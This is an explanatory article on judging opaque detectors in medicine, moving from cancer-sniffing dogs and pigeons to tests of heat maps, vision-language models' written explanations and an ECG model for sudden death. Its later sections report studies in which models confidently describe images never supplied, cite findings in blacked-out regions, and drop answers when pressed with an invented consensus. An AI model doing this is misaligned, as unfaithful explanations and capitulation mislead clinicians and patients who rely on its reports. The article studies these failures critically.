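In 1989, doctors in London reported that a dog's interest in a spot on its owner's skin had led to the discovery of a melanoma. *eNose technologies in the detection of cancer*, a review of electronic noses, traces the research that followed. In 2004, British researchers trained six dogs to pick out urine from patients with bladder cancer. The dogs were right 41% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. Later teams reported much higher figures. In 2015, two German shepherds in Milan reached a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 98.2% for prostate cancer. In *Accuracy of Canine Scent Detection of Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a double-blind study of blood serum, three dogs reached a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.5%, after the researchers had dropped a fourth dog for lack of motivation.

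Many trials present samples in rows with a fixed number of positives, which inflates specificity. Suppose each row has one cancer sample and four healthy ones, and the dog stops once per row. Even if it is always wrong, it passes three of the four healthy samples, so its specificity can't fall below 75%. A dog that stops at random averages 80%. The task is also easier than it would be in a clinic, because the dog only has to find the sample in the row that smells most like cancer, while a clinic needs to know whether one particular person has the disease.

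Hackner, Errhalt and colleagues (2016), in *Canine scent detection for the diagnosis of lung cancer*, removed this advantage. They collected breath from 29 patients with untreated lung cancer and 93 smokers and ex-smokers with no sign of it. Each set of samples could include zero to five positives, and the test was double-blind. Hadley (2016), in *Dogs detecting cancer*, reports that six dogs, trained for six months on 150 samples, recognised 78.6% of the positives but only 34.4% of the negatives, which means they flagged about two-thirds of the samples from people without cancer. The positive predictive value was 30.9%, not much higher than the 24% of volunteers who had lung cancer, so a flag was weak evidence of the disease.

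Hackner and colleagues suspect that stress affected the dogs' performance. If nobody in the room knows the answer, nobody can reward the dog for getting it right, and a set with no positive samples gives the dog no chance to succeed. The fixed rows in earlier trials may also have inflated dogs' scores. Separating these explanations would require testing the same dogs in both formats. Dogs have done poorly in other tests too. *Non-Invasive Detection of Tumors by Volatile Organic Compounds in Urine*, a 2025 review, lists lung cancer tests in which dogs had a specificity between 8.3% and 33.3%.

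The choice of people without cancer matters just as much. In *Transcutaneous canine breast cancer detection in Tunisia*, a Belgian Malinois sniffed compresses that women had worn on the breast overnight. It correctly classified 84% of samples from 100 hospital patients with breast cancer and 81% of those from 100 healthy volunteers. *A prospective trial for breast cancer diagnosis by canine odorology* (2025) used similar compresses, but all 181 women were about to have a biopsy. Of these, 107 had cancer and 74 had benign lesions. A single randomly chosen dog did no better than guessing, as it flagged 68% of the cancer samples and 73% of the benign ones.

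The two trials used different dogs and different training, so the controls may not explain the whole gap. But cancer patients at a hospital differ from healthy volunteers in many ways that could affect how they smell, and a dog can do well by noticing any of these differences. Detecting cancer among women with a lump, who most need an answer, is a much harder test.

The largest recent studies combine dogs with software. *Non-invasive multiple cancer screening using trained detection canines and artificial intelligence* (Half, Ovcharenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a double-blind test of breath samples from 1,386 people in Israel, 338 of whom had cancer. The samples were presented in sets of six, with zero to two positives in each. Sensors and cameras recorded how each Labrador behaved as it sniffed, and software used the recordings to produce a verdict. The final result was the majority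 verdict of four dog-and-software units. For the four cancers on which the dogs had trained, sensitivity was 93.9% and specificity 94.3%. When the team counted only whether a single dog sat down, sensitivity was 64.4% and specificity 93.9%. The more accurate method therefore combines two opaque systems, the dog and the software.

The cancer patients were older than the others, but the system wrongly flagged only 10 of the 135 people aged 65 and over without cancer, which suggests the dogs weren't just smelling age. A bigger problem is that the team excluded everyone with a benign tumour, the group the dogs failed on in the breast trial. SpotitEarly, the company that developed the test, also ran the laboratory. In July 2025 it started a double-blind study, *Identification of Breast Cancer in Breath Samples Using Trained Detection Dogs*, which plans to enrol 1,204 women due for routine screening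 or a biopsy. The study will be more informative if the analysis keeps the women with benign lumps.

Another team published similar figures in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology* in 2026. The team reported a sensitivity of 90.8% and a specificity of 91.3% among 1,502 people and called for a trial in a true screening population, according to the abstract reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026). However, The Medical Republic's *Pairing man's best friend with statistical modelling to sniff out cancer* explains that the system combined the dogs' responses with the patients' demographic information. The figures therefore don't measure the dogs' sense of smell alone.

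### Rats whose answers a laboratory checks

In Tanzania, the charity APOPO routinely uses trained giant African pouched rats to detect tuberculosis by sniffing sputum, the mucus that patients cough up. Clinics first examine the samples under a microscope, a method that misses many cases. The rats then sniff the samples, and laboratory staff re-examine any that the rats pick out but the clinic had found negative. Only a positive laboratory result counts as a diagnosis. In 2010, using the rats raised the number of patients found by roughly 40%.

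This arrangement requires little trust in the rats. A false alarm takes some laboratory time, and a correct flag finds a patient whom the clinic would have sent home. Trainers can also reward the rats for finding samples the clinic already knew were positive, which avoids the problem that Hackner and colleagues ran into. But the staff don't recheck every sample the rats ignore, so the programme's own results provide much less information about the patients it misses.

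A clinic could use an opaque model in the same way wherever a second test can check its answers.

### Pigeons and the difference between learning and memory

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, taught pigeons to judge images of breast tissue. A bird pecked one button for benign and another for malignant, and got food if it was right. In 15 days, four birds went from 50% correct to 85%. The researchers then mixed in images the birds had never seen, and gave food for any answer so that the birds couldn't learn from the test. The birds scored 85% on the new images and 87% on the familiar ones.

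Pictures of cancer tended to be darker and have more contrast, so the birds might have learned nothing about tissue. To check, the team trained four other pigeons on single-colour pictures with brightness and contrast evened out. These birds learned the training set equally well but scored about 70% on new images. Colour and brightness had helped the first birds, but something in the structure of the tissue must have helped too.

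The pigeons failed at judging masses in mammograms, a task radiologists got right about 80% of the time. After 80 days of training, two of the four birds had reached about 80% on the training pictures. But the group scored 50% on new pictures on the first day and 44% over the next four days, because the birds had memorised the training pictures. If the team had tested them only on the training pictures, two of the birds would have looked as accurate as the radiologists.

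Levenson and colleagues also added up the votes of four birds. Individual birds had AUCs from 0.73 to 0.85, and the combined votes had an AUC of 0.99. The birds had already trained on all 48 images, which makes the 0.99 less impressive.

The pigeons were looking at pictures that any pathologist can read, so they weren't really using a sense people lack, and their mistakes were easy to interpret. The benign image that gave them the most trouble had densely packed cells, which at low magnification can look like a sheet of cancer cells. Researchers can't examine a model's mistakes in this way if they can't see the signal it uses.

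### Right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if he couldn't see the questioner or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in people's posture and faces. His answers were correct and his owner was not cheating, but even a long record of correct answers would not have exposed the problem as long as every questioner knew the answer.

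Something similar may happen with working dogs. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) reports an experiment in which 18 teams of handlers and drug or explosives dogs searched a church (UC Davis, 2011) that contained neither drugs nor explosives. The researchers told the handlers that red paper marked a hidden scent in two of the four rooms. They also hid sausages and tennis balls in two rooms to distract the dogs. Each team searched every room twice, and handlers reported 225 alerts in the 144 searches, all of them wrong. In the rooms with paper, the alerts clustered around it, and handlers reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausages and balls. The average number of alerts was about the same in all conditions, so the paper mainly affected where handlers reported them.

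An observer wrote down what the handlers called out. The dogs may have picked up cues from handlers who expected a find, or the handlers may have mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert, and either would produce the same record.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) followed this up in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filming 59 teams. Each team searched three areas, the last of which was empty. Some handlers knew that there were two hidden scents in total, and the others had no information. Teams in the two groups raised false alerts about equally often. But handlers in both groups later reported expecting a scent in the empty area at similar rates. The information may not have changed what they believed, in which case the experiment couldn't show how handlers' beliefs affect false alerts. In a second experiment, a judge who knew where the scent was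 either watched the search or faced a wall, and accuracy was similar in both conditions. False alerts were common, with 40% of professional teams and 51% of hobby teams raising one in the empty area.

The animal studies suggest four precautions, each against a different way of being right for the wrong reason:

- Nobody who is in the room with the animal knows which samples are positive, so there are no cues to read.
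- The number of positives varies and is sometimes zero, so the animal can't succeed by choosing the best of the row.
- The test uses people whose samples played no part in training, so memory doesn't help.
- Patients and controls come from the same clinics with the same complaints, and staff treat all the samples alike, so cancer is the main thing that differs.

Double-blinding covers only the first of these, though people often treat it as a sign that the whole study is sound. The Tunisian test was double-blind, but a dog that had learned the smell of a hospital would still have scored well.

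A model analyzing stored images can't pick up cues from people's faces as Hans did. The fourth precaution is the hardest to apply to models, because a hospital may photograph its sickest patients with a different machine, and a model could learn to detect the machine instead of the disease. Like an animal's handler, a clinician who expects disease may also give more weight to a score that agrees with her.

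### When chemistry catches up with the nose

People may eventually identify what a sense they lack is detecting. Joy Milne, a retired Scottish nurse, noticed a change in her husband's smell years before doctors diagnosed him with Parkinson's disease. Researchers in Edinburgh gave her T-shirts worn by six people with the disease and six without. She picked out all six patients and one man from the other group, whom doctors diagnosed with Parkinson's some months later. Even if he counts as an error, she got 11 of 12 right, and someone guessing would do at least that well only about 0.3% of the time.

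Chemists at the University of Manchester then looked for the source in sebum, the oily substance that skin produces. They compared samples from 43 people with Parkinson's and 21 without, and checked the result on another 31 people. They found altered levels of several compounds in the people with Parkinson's, including eicosane and perillic aldehyde. When the chemists gave Milne these compounds, she said they smelled very similar to the disease. The chemical differences alone show that a signal exists, but not that Milne was using it. Her response to the compounds is evidence that the explanation is faithful.

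Chemists have had less success identifying what dogs smell. dvm360's *Are canine cancer sniffers the real deal* names two compounds, 1-butanol and 2-pentanone, that are more concentrated in the breath of lung cancer patients, but adds that no compound or combination has yet been accurate enough for clinical use. In *A Proof of Concept*, Fischer-Tenhagen, Johnen and colleagues used two trained dogs alongside chemical analysis to investigate such compounds.

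Another approach is to train a model to imitate the dog. Scientific American's *AI System Can Sniff Out Disease as Well as Dogs Do* describes a team that trained two dogs on urine from men with and without prostate cancer. The team then ran the samples through a machine that separates and measures their chemicals, and trained a neural network to imitate the dogs from those measurements. The network recognised 71% of positive samples and 70 to 76% of negative ones, about as well as the dogs. Hiroaki Matsunami, a geneticist outside the team, thought this made the dogs' black box "less obscure". Researchers can now investigate which chemicals influence the network, but the dogs may rely on different ones, because two systems can agree on most samples without using the same chemicals.

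### Where the comparison with models breaks down

A trial of a dog is mostly evidence about that dog. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs had lower sensitivity with a second handler, and three of them wouldn't work for that handler at all. A developer can install identical copies of a model at thousands of hospitals, and each will give the same output for the same image, whoever runs it. Evidence from one large trial therefore applies more widely for a model than for a dog, provided that the patients and cameras are similar. Unlike a dog, a model isn't affected by boredom or hunger and doesn't need rewards during a test.

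Copies of a model also share every mistake. Half and colleagues gained from using several dogs because the dogs erred on different samples. If each dog finds 64.4% of cancers and the dogs' errors are independent, a majority vote of four, with a fifth to break ties, finds about 76% and raises specificity from 93.9% to 99.8%. Four copies of one model would all give the same answer, so a vote would not improve accuracy. A dog that becomes less accurate affects one clinic, but if a widely used model misreads images from a new type of camera, the error affects every hospital that uses the model with that camera. Staff can't discover the error by comparing results with colleagues who use the same model.

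Researchers can also study a model in ways they cannot study a dog. They can read every parameter, and they can run the model on thousands of slightly different versions of one image without it tiring or learning from them. Dieck and colleagues did a simple version of this by sliding a grey square across retinal photographs. Dreyer's comparison therefore makes models sound harder to study than they are, although reading the parameters may still not produce anything a clinician can use.

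The most important difference is the input. People can't examine a smell without instruments, and chemists took years to work out part of what Milne had noticed. A retinal photograph is already on the clinician's screen. The model receives the same pixels, so it is less like a creature with an extra sense than like one of Levenson's pigeons, which responded to something in a picture that people could also see. The file can record differences in brightness too small for the eye, but a computer can exaggerate those differences or mark where they are for a person to see.

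## Tests of heat maps and written explanations

Developers usually mark where a model found its signal with a heat map. They can also ask a model that handles both images and text to explain its answer in words. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation for faithfulness, but mostly on findings that radiologists can see. A method that fails on those findings is unlikely to do better on a signal nobody can see, and some of the tests are impossible for such a signal.

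### How software draws a heat map

The simplest kind is a gradient map. If $y$ is the model's score for a disease and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the software calculates

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

for every pixel. This is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), give the example of a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so the map simply displays the model's weights. In a deep network the gradient also depends on the picture. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, if the score has already levelled off. Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by adding up the gradients as the picture fades in from a blank one.

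*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that is now among the most common in radiology. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which turns the picture into a stack of small grids. Each grid $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. For the score $y$ of a chosen diagnosis, the software then takes four steps:

1. It calculates the gradient of $y$ with respect to every cell of every grid.
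2. It averages these gradients over the $Z$ cells of each grid, which gives the grid a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

4. It enlarges the result to the size of the picture and colours it.

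Suppose there are two grids, with weights 2 and −1. A cell where the two patterns have strengths 3 and 1 gets $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$ and looks hot. A cell with strengths 1 and 4 gets $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 4 = -2$, which becomes 0, so it looks cold even though the second pattern counted against the diagnosis there.

The map is also coarse. Many common networks reduce a picture 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth blobs on the finished map come from enlarging this grid. Such a grid can't trace a thin blood vessel or show the angle between two vessels.

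Occlusion maps, like the ones Dieck and colleagues made with a grey square, don't use gradients. Each map requires running the network many times, which was practical in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* because the study had only 20 lung images.

### Maps that hardly depend on the model

A heat map that explains a model should change when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the maps. They also drew maps for networks trained on random labels, which contain no real pattern to learn. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. The others produced a sensible-looking map for a picture of a handwritten zero even when the network could only guess.

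*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, contrasts two of the methods. Plain gradient maps changed a lot as the network's weights became random. Maps from guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients on their way back through the network, stayed much the same. They seem to trace the edges in the picture, which don't depend on what the network has learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained and an untrained network may both trace that object. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and gave a different map for a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a method is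 faithful, because a map can depend on the network's weights without accurately showing what they do.

The randomisation test is useful for imperceptible signals because it doesn't require anyone to know what the right heat map looks like, but it can only rule methods out.

### Agreement with radiologists' outlines

If people can see the disease, researchers can compare a heat map with an expert's outline of it. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods this way on ten findings. Radiologists drew a reference outline of each finding, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the findings again to show how well people agree. The team scored both the maps and the second group's outlines by dividing the area they shared with the reference outline by the total area the two covered. The team also counted hits,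 where the single most representative point lay inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but it did worse than the radiologists. Its overlap was 24.0% lower on average in the version published in 2022 (26.6% in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. For example, the model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point lay on the device only 35.7% of the time.

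Grad-CAM may have misreported what the model used, or the model may have recognised devices from something else in the picture, in which case a faithful map ought to miss them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which happened. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes a map's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how well it matches what a clinician expects. Comparing maps with outlines measures plausibility.

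The problem persists with newer models. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded radiologists talking through chest X-rays while using a cursor to trace the areas they were looking at. The team trained one model on the spoken reasoning alone and another on both the reasoning and the traces, then drew Grad-CAM heat maps for both models on 300 new X-rays. The correlation between the maps and the radiologists' traces was 0.083 for the first model and −0.004 for the second. Yet radiologists rated the second model's written reasoning higher for naming the right location. Either training on the traces didn't change which areas of the image the model uses, or Grad-CAM is unreliable for this type of model.

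A heat map of an imperceptible signal can't be checked against a hand-drawn outline, because nobody can see where the signal is. The review warns that different heat map methods often disagree, and that choosing the map that fits one's clinical intuition is confirmation bias. Clinicians have no such intuition about a signal they can't perceive. If one map marks the optic disc and another the edge of the retina, inspecting them won't show which is right.

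### Deleting the marked region

A more direct test is to delete or alter the region that the map marks, run the model again and measure the change in its output. If the map is faithful, deleting that region should change the output more than deleting a region of the same size elsewhere. Researchers often delete pixels gradually, from the hottest to the coolest, and plot how quickly the score falls, or they start with an empty picture and add the hottest pixels first. Neither version requires an expert who can see the signal.

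Removed pixels have to be replaced with something. A black square is unlike anything in the training images, so the score may change because the picture looks strange rather than because the signal is gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reviews attempts to avoid this problem. One is to remove the pixels that the heat map ranks highest from all the images and retrain the model. In a benchmark of this type, several heat map methods did little better than random rankings. But the retrained model is a different model, and if the signal is present in several places, it can learn to use the copies that remain. Another option is to fill the gap with realistic values. Many recent networks, called vision transformers, process a picture as a set of patches, and for these it is better to make the network skip the marked patches. According to the case study,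 this is not yet common practice in medical imaging.

Heat maps that look better can also score worse in deletion tests. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-ranked parts of chest X-rays and measured how well the model's prediction held up. Guided integrated gradients, a variant of the method described above, scored 0.735, and a random mask scored 0.683. Grad-CAM scored only 0.594, although its maps looked more focused to the authors, who advise caution about the metric. But a random mask keeps small pieces from all over the image, so it would score well if the model used widely scattered information. In that case, the scores would be evidence against the maps rather than the metric.

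Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a large audit, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, in which they asked AI systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays and then changed only the picture. They swapped in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. For 452 X-rays on which a radiologist had marked the finding, they also blacked out either the marked region or an equal region elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. Five of the systems in the table process both images and text. For reference, the audit also included RAD-DINO, an image-only network, with a simple classifier added for each finding.

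| System | Swap, same correct answer | Swap, opposite correct answer | Marked region blacked out | Equal region blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 17.7% | 59.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | too few answers | too few answers |
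| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of each system's correct answers that changed, from Lotfinia and colleagues.*

RAD-DINO reacted most to an X-ray from a patient with the opposite answer, so it clearly used the image. But hiding the region that the radiologist had marked changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may have found evidence outside the region, such as other signs that accompany the disease. Alternatively, the black rectangle covering the region may have affected the answers by making the X-ray look strange. RAD-DINO usually answered yes when shown pure noise or a photograph of a cat, while the image-text models that used the X-rays answered no whenever they answered at all. The finding was present in all 452 X-rays, so the correct answer was always yes. If the rectangle had a similar effect, it would push RAD-DINO towards the answer it had already given and the others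 away from theirs. Masking an equal region elsewhere helps to control for this, and on that comparison all four systems that used the image depended on the marked region to some extent.

A diffuse signal is harder to map because no region stands out. In the invented picture with 10,000 equally informative pixels, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a faithful map would be one flat colour. But software usually sets the colour scale to span each map's lowest and highest values, which would make small errors in the learned weights look like convincing hot spots. Deleting any tenth of the pixels would lower the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, and deleting any half would still leave 0.84. A small change after deleting the highlighted pixels can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the signal is everywhere. Researchers can test which is true by deleting random regions of increasing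 size. If accuracy falls at the same slow rate wherever they delete, the signal is probably spread out.

Even a successful deletion test shows only where the signal is. To identify the signal, researchers have to change one property of the region and keep the others the same, as Levenson's team did when they evened out the colour and brightness of the pigeons' pictures.

### What a heat map can still do

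Heat maps are still useful for catching some errors. The review for radiologists suggests checking whether a map marks labels, artefacts or patient identifiers instead of anatomy. If the hottest area is a letter printed in the corner of an X-ray, people can suspect a problem without understanding the disease. A developer can then erase the letter and see whether the score changes, which tests both the map and the model. But a hot area inside the body doesn't show that the model has found a real biological signal, because it may equally reflect how a particular scanner renders that tissue.

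A heat map can also show people where to look. *AI-based detection of temporal changes in MR-Linac images* studied a model that puts scans taken during prostate radiotherapy in chronological order. A radiologist attempted the same task using only the regions the maps highlighted, and recorded the reason for each decision. This is a good design for imperceptible signals because it tests whether a person can find something in those regions without seeing the rest of the scan. The highlighted regions covered parts of several organs, so the maps alone left many candidates for the signal.

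### Whether written explanations report what the model used

Models that process images and text can write explanations that read like a radiologist's. To judge whether such an explanation is faithful, researchers have to check that the image determines what the text says and that the text determines the model's answer.

The simplest way to check the first link is to leave out the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in such evaluations, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often gave urgent ones, such as a heart attack or melanoma.

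Asadi and colleagues also found that four such models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on standard image benchmarks when the images were missing. They then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. The model learned patterns in how people write the questions, which let it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

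This proves that a model can write a convincing explanation without a picture, but not that it ignores a picture when it has one. Swapping or masking the picture tests that better, and the results vary widely between models. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question whatever the picture showed, while three other image-text models changed about half of their correct answers when the right answer changed. The audit tested answers, not explanations, but an explanation can't truthfully cite the picture if the picture had no effect on the answer.

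Sharma and colleagues tested the written reasoning itself by blacking out the part of an X-ray that showed a finding and counting how often a model still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47.4% of cases, and the model they had trained on radiologists' reasoning and cursor traces did so in 4%. A model can also get a low figure by rarely reporting disease, which may have lowered Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's figure of 19.6%. On two other sets of X-rays, that model classified only 4.3% of the diseased cases correctly. When the team supplied no image, all four models they tested reported disease every time.

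Reading the explanations doesn't reveal these failures. In a blind comparison, three radiologists rated reasoning about 300 X-rays on a scale from 1 to 5. Text by radiologists averaged 4.81, GPT 5.2 scored 4.14 and MedGemma 1.5 scored 4.13, even though MedGemma often reports findings in blacked-out regions. How firmly a model keeps to its answer doesn't reveal the failures either. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 questions from an Italian medical examination, with either the real image or a blank one, and then pressed it to change its answers. When the researchers cited an invented consensus against its answer, the model changed it in 94.4% of cases with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. When they only expressed doubt, it changed its answer in 62.5% of cases with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. The model had identified the image as blank on 35 of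 the 60 questions, but that didn't make it noticeably more likely to change its answers.

The second link, from text to answer, looks stronger. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's written reasoning about a scan, such as left to right or present to absent, and had the model continue from the altered text. The answer changed to match the edit in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered very few answers, so the models were responding to the content. They followed changes between left and right least often.

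LLaVA-Med's answers usually followed its reasoning in this experiment, but in the audit it made no use of the X-ray. The questions differed, so the two results may not describe the same behaviour. Still, both links matter, because a model could base its answer entirely on its written reasoning and base that reasoning on nothing in the image. Bhowal and colleagues also found that both models relied more on the text when a grey rectangle replaced the image.

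All of these tests used findings that doctors can see and name. Written explanations are likely to be worse for imperceptible signals, because models learn to write about scans from text by people, who cannot describe something they have never noticed. A model asked why a retina looks female can mention the disc, the vessels or the macula, and an ophthalmologist may find that answer reasonable whether or not the model used those features. Concept-based methods, which check whether a model's score depends on a concept such as a spiky tumour edge, have a similar limit because people must first supply example images of the concept.

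A specific written explanation can at least be tested. If the explanation is that the score depends on the colour of the optic disc, a developer can change the colour, keep everything else the same and run the model again. If the score doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong. If it does, the colour affects the score, although the explanation may have been right only by chance.

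## Experiments that redraw a scan or trace to reveal the signal

To test whether a feature such as the colour of the optic disc affects a model's score, a developer has to think of that feature first. Counterfactual images can help people find signals they haven't noticed. A separate network redraws a patient's scan or heart trace to raise the model's score, and people compare the result with the original. If they can describe the difference, they can measure it in real patients and find out whether it predicts the disease.

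In June 2026 a team led by Ziad Obermeyer at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that it had used such an experiment to find a shape in the ordinary electrocardiogram (ECG) that is associated with a higher risk of sudden death. As far as the team knows, no cardiologist had described the shape before.

### How the redrawing works

When researchers alter an image to raise a network's score, they allow only changes that a generative model can produce. Changing the pixels directly usually fails to reveal the signal, because tiny scattered changes that look like noise can change the score a lot.

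One common type of generative model has two halves. An encoder compresses a trace $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code $z$, and a decoder $G$ turns the code back into a trace. Training adjusts both halves until $G(z)$ closely resembles $x$. After that, codes similar to those of real patients should also decode into realistic heartbeats. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Researchers train a classifier $f$ to predict the outcome, and check its accuracy on new patients.
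2. They train the generative model on recordings of the same kind.
3. They encode a real low-risk patient's trace and calculate how fast the classifier's score would change with each number in the code. They move the code a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the score:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

4. They repeat this many times and decode each new code, which gives a series of frames running from low risk to high risk.
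5. People watch the series, name what changes and write a formula to measure it.
6. They apply the formula to real patients and see whether it predicts the outcome.

Suppose the code has only two numbers, one for the width of a wave and one for its height, and the score rises by 3 for each unit of width and by 1 for each unit of height. With a step size of 0.1, the code moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1). After ten such steps it reaches (3, 1), and the score has risen by $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. Over these steps, the wave becomes much wider and slightly taller.

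The frames show which change alters the classifier's score, but not whether the same change matters in patients, so a study that stops before the measurements provides only a hypothesis.

### A model for sudden cardiac death

Implanted defibrillators can stop many of the heart rhythms that kill people suddenly, but doctors struggle to tell who needs one. They mostly rely on the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), an ultrasound measure of what share of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports Obermeyer's complaint that many people who die suddenly never had the ultrasound or had a normal result, and that most defibrillators implanted because of the ultrasound never fire.

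His team trained a standard 64-layer network on ten-second ECGs. The dataset had 441,614 recordings from roughly 180,000 patients in one Swedish region, with labels taken from linked death certificates.

The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the team's replies, shows that the team set aside 40% of the Swedish data for a final test. The first draft used only the other 60%, half for training and half for checking results. The team promised to retrain the model on that full 60%, freeze it, and then run it on the untouched 40%. Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the results of that final test, on 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC for sudden cardiac death within a year was 0.872. The model flagged 2.2% of the sample, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year.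 Reduced LVEF identified 1.9% of the sample, and 4.6% of that group died suddenly within a year.

These rates are easier to judge as numbers of people, so the table applies them to a hypothetical 100,000 people. It assumes one recording per person because the study counted recordings, and many patients had several.

| Per 100,000 people | ECG model | Reduced LVEF |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,200 | 1,900 |
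| Flagged, and die suddenly within a year | 154 | 87 |
| Flagged, and do not | 2,046 | 1,813 |

*Calculated from the rates that Patient Care Online reports.*

The model does better than the ultrasound measure, but about 13 of every 14 people it flags don't die suddenly in the following year. It also misses many deaths. In the Swedish data that the team used to check its first draft, 0.52% of recordings were followed by a sudden death within a year. If the rate was similar in the final test, the model flagged only about 30% of the people who died suddenly.

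The model and the ultrasound mostly flag different people, since 86.1% of the model's high-risk group had no known reduction in left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF). Some of these patients may have had weak hearts that nobody had measured, because about 78% of the recordings in the draft's checking sample came from patients with no LVEF on record. A fairer comparison uses patients whose LVEF was measured and normal. Among them, the model found a group with a sudden death rate of 6.4%, compared with 4.6% for patients with reduced LVEF.

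### Testing it elsewhere, and on other deaths

The American test used a different outcome, ventricular fibrillation or ventricular tachycardia, the dangerous rhythms behind many sudden deaths. According to Patient Care Online, the AUC was 0.822, and of the 2.2% of recordings the model rated riskiest, 29.1% were followed by such a rhythm within a year, compared with 3.8% of all recordings. In a group of 100,000 people, the model would flag 2,200, of whom 640 would have such a rhythm within a year, about a sixth of the 3,800 total cases. These rhythms can stop by themselves, so the 29.1% isn't comparable with the 7.0% in Sweden. In Taiwan, the model distinguished patients who later had an arrest caused by a faulty rhythm from controls, with an AUC of 0.767, but the hospital's registry contained fewer than 100 such patients.

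One reviewer in the *Peer Review File* suggested moving the results from these populations to a supplement or dropping them, because the populations were so unlike the Swedish one. The team kept them, arguing that every definition of sudden cardiac death has flaws and that a model which does well on several is more convincing. This seems right for ranking patients but is less reassuring about cut-offs. When the team applied the draft model's Swedish cut-off to the American recordings, it flagged 22.6% of them instead of 1.8%. The team attributes this to a sicker and more unequal population. The dangerous rhythms were about four times as common in the American records, although American hospitals also have financial reasons to look for and record them. Whatever the cause, an American hospital that used the Swedish cut-off would have to follow up more than a fifth of its patients.

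A model could also predict sudden death by recognising people who are old or very ill. To check for this, the team ran what it called a placebo test, which measured how well the model predicted arrests that a faulty rhythm had not caused. In the draft, the AUC was 0.585 for these arrests and 0.769 for arrests due to a faulty rhythm. A general detector of frailty should have scored about the same on both. The margin of error for the lower figure ran from 0.545 to 0.662, which is above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model seems to pick up a little general risk too.

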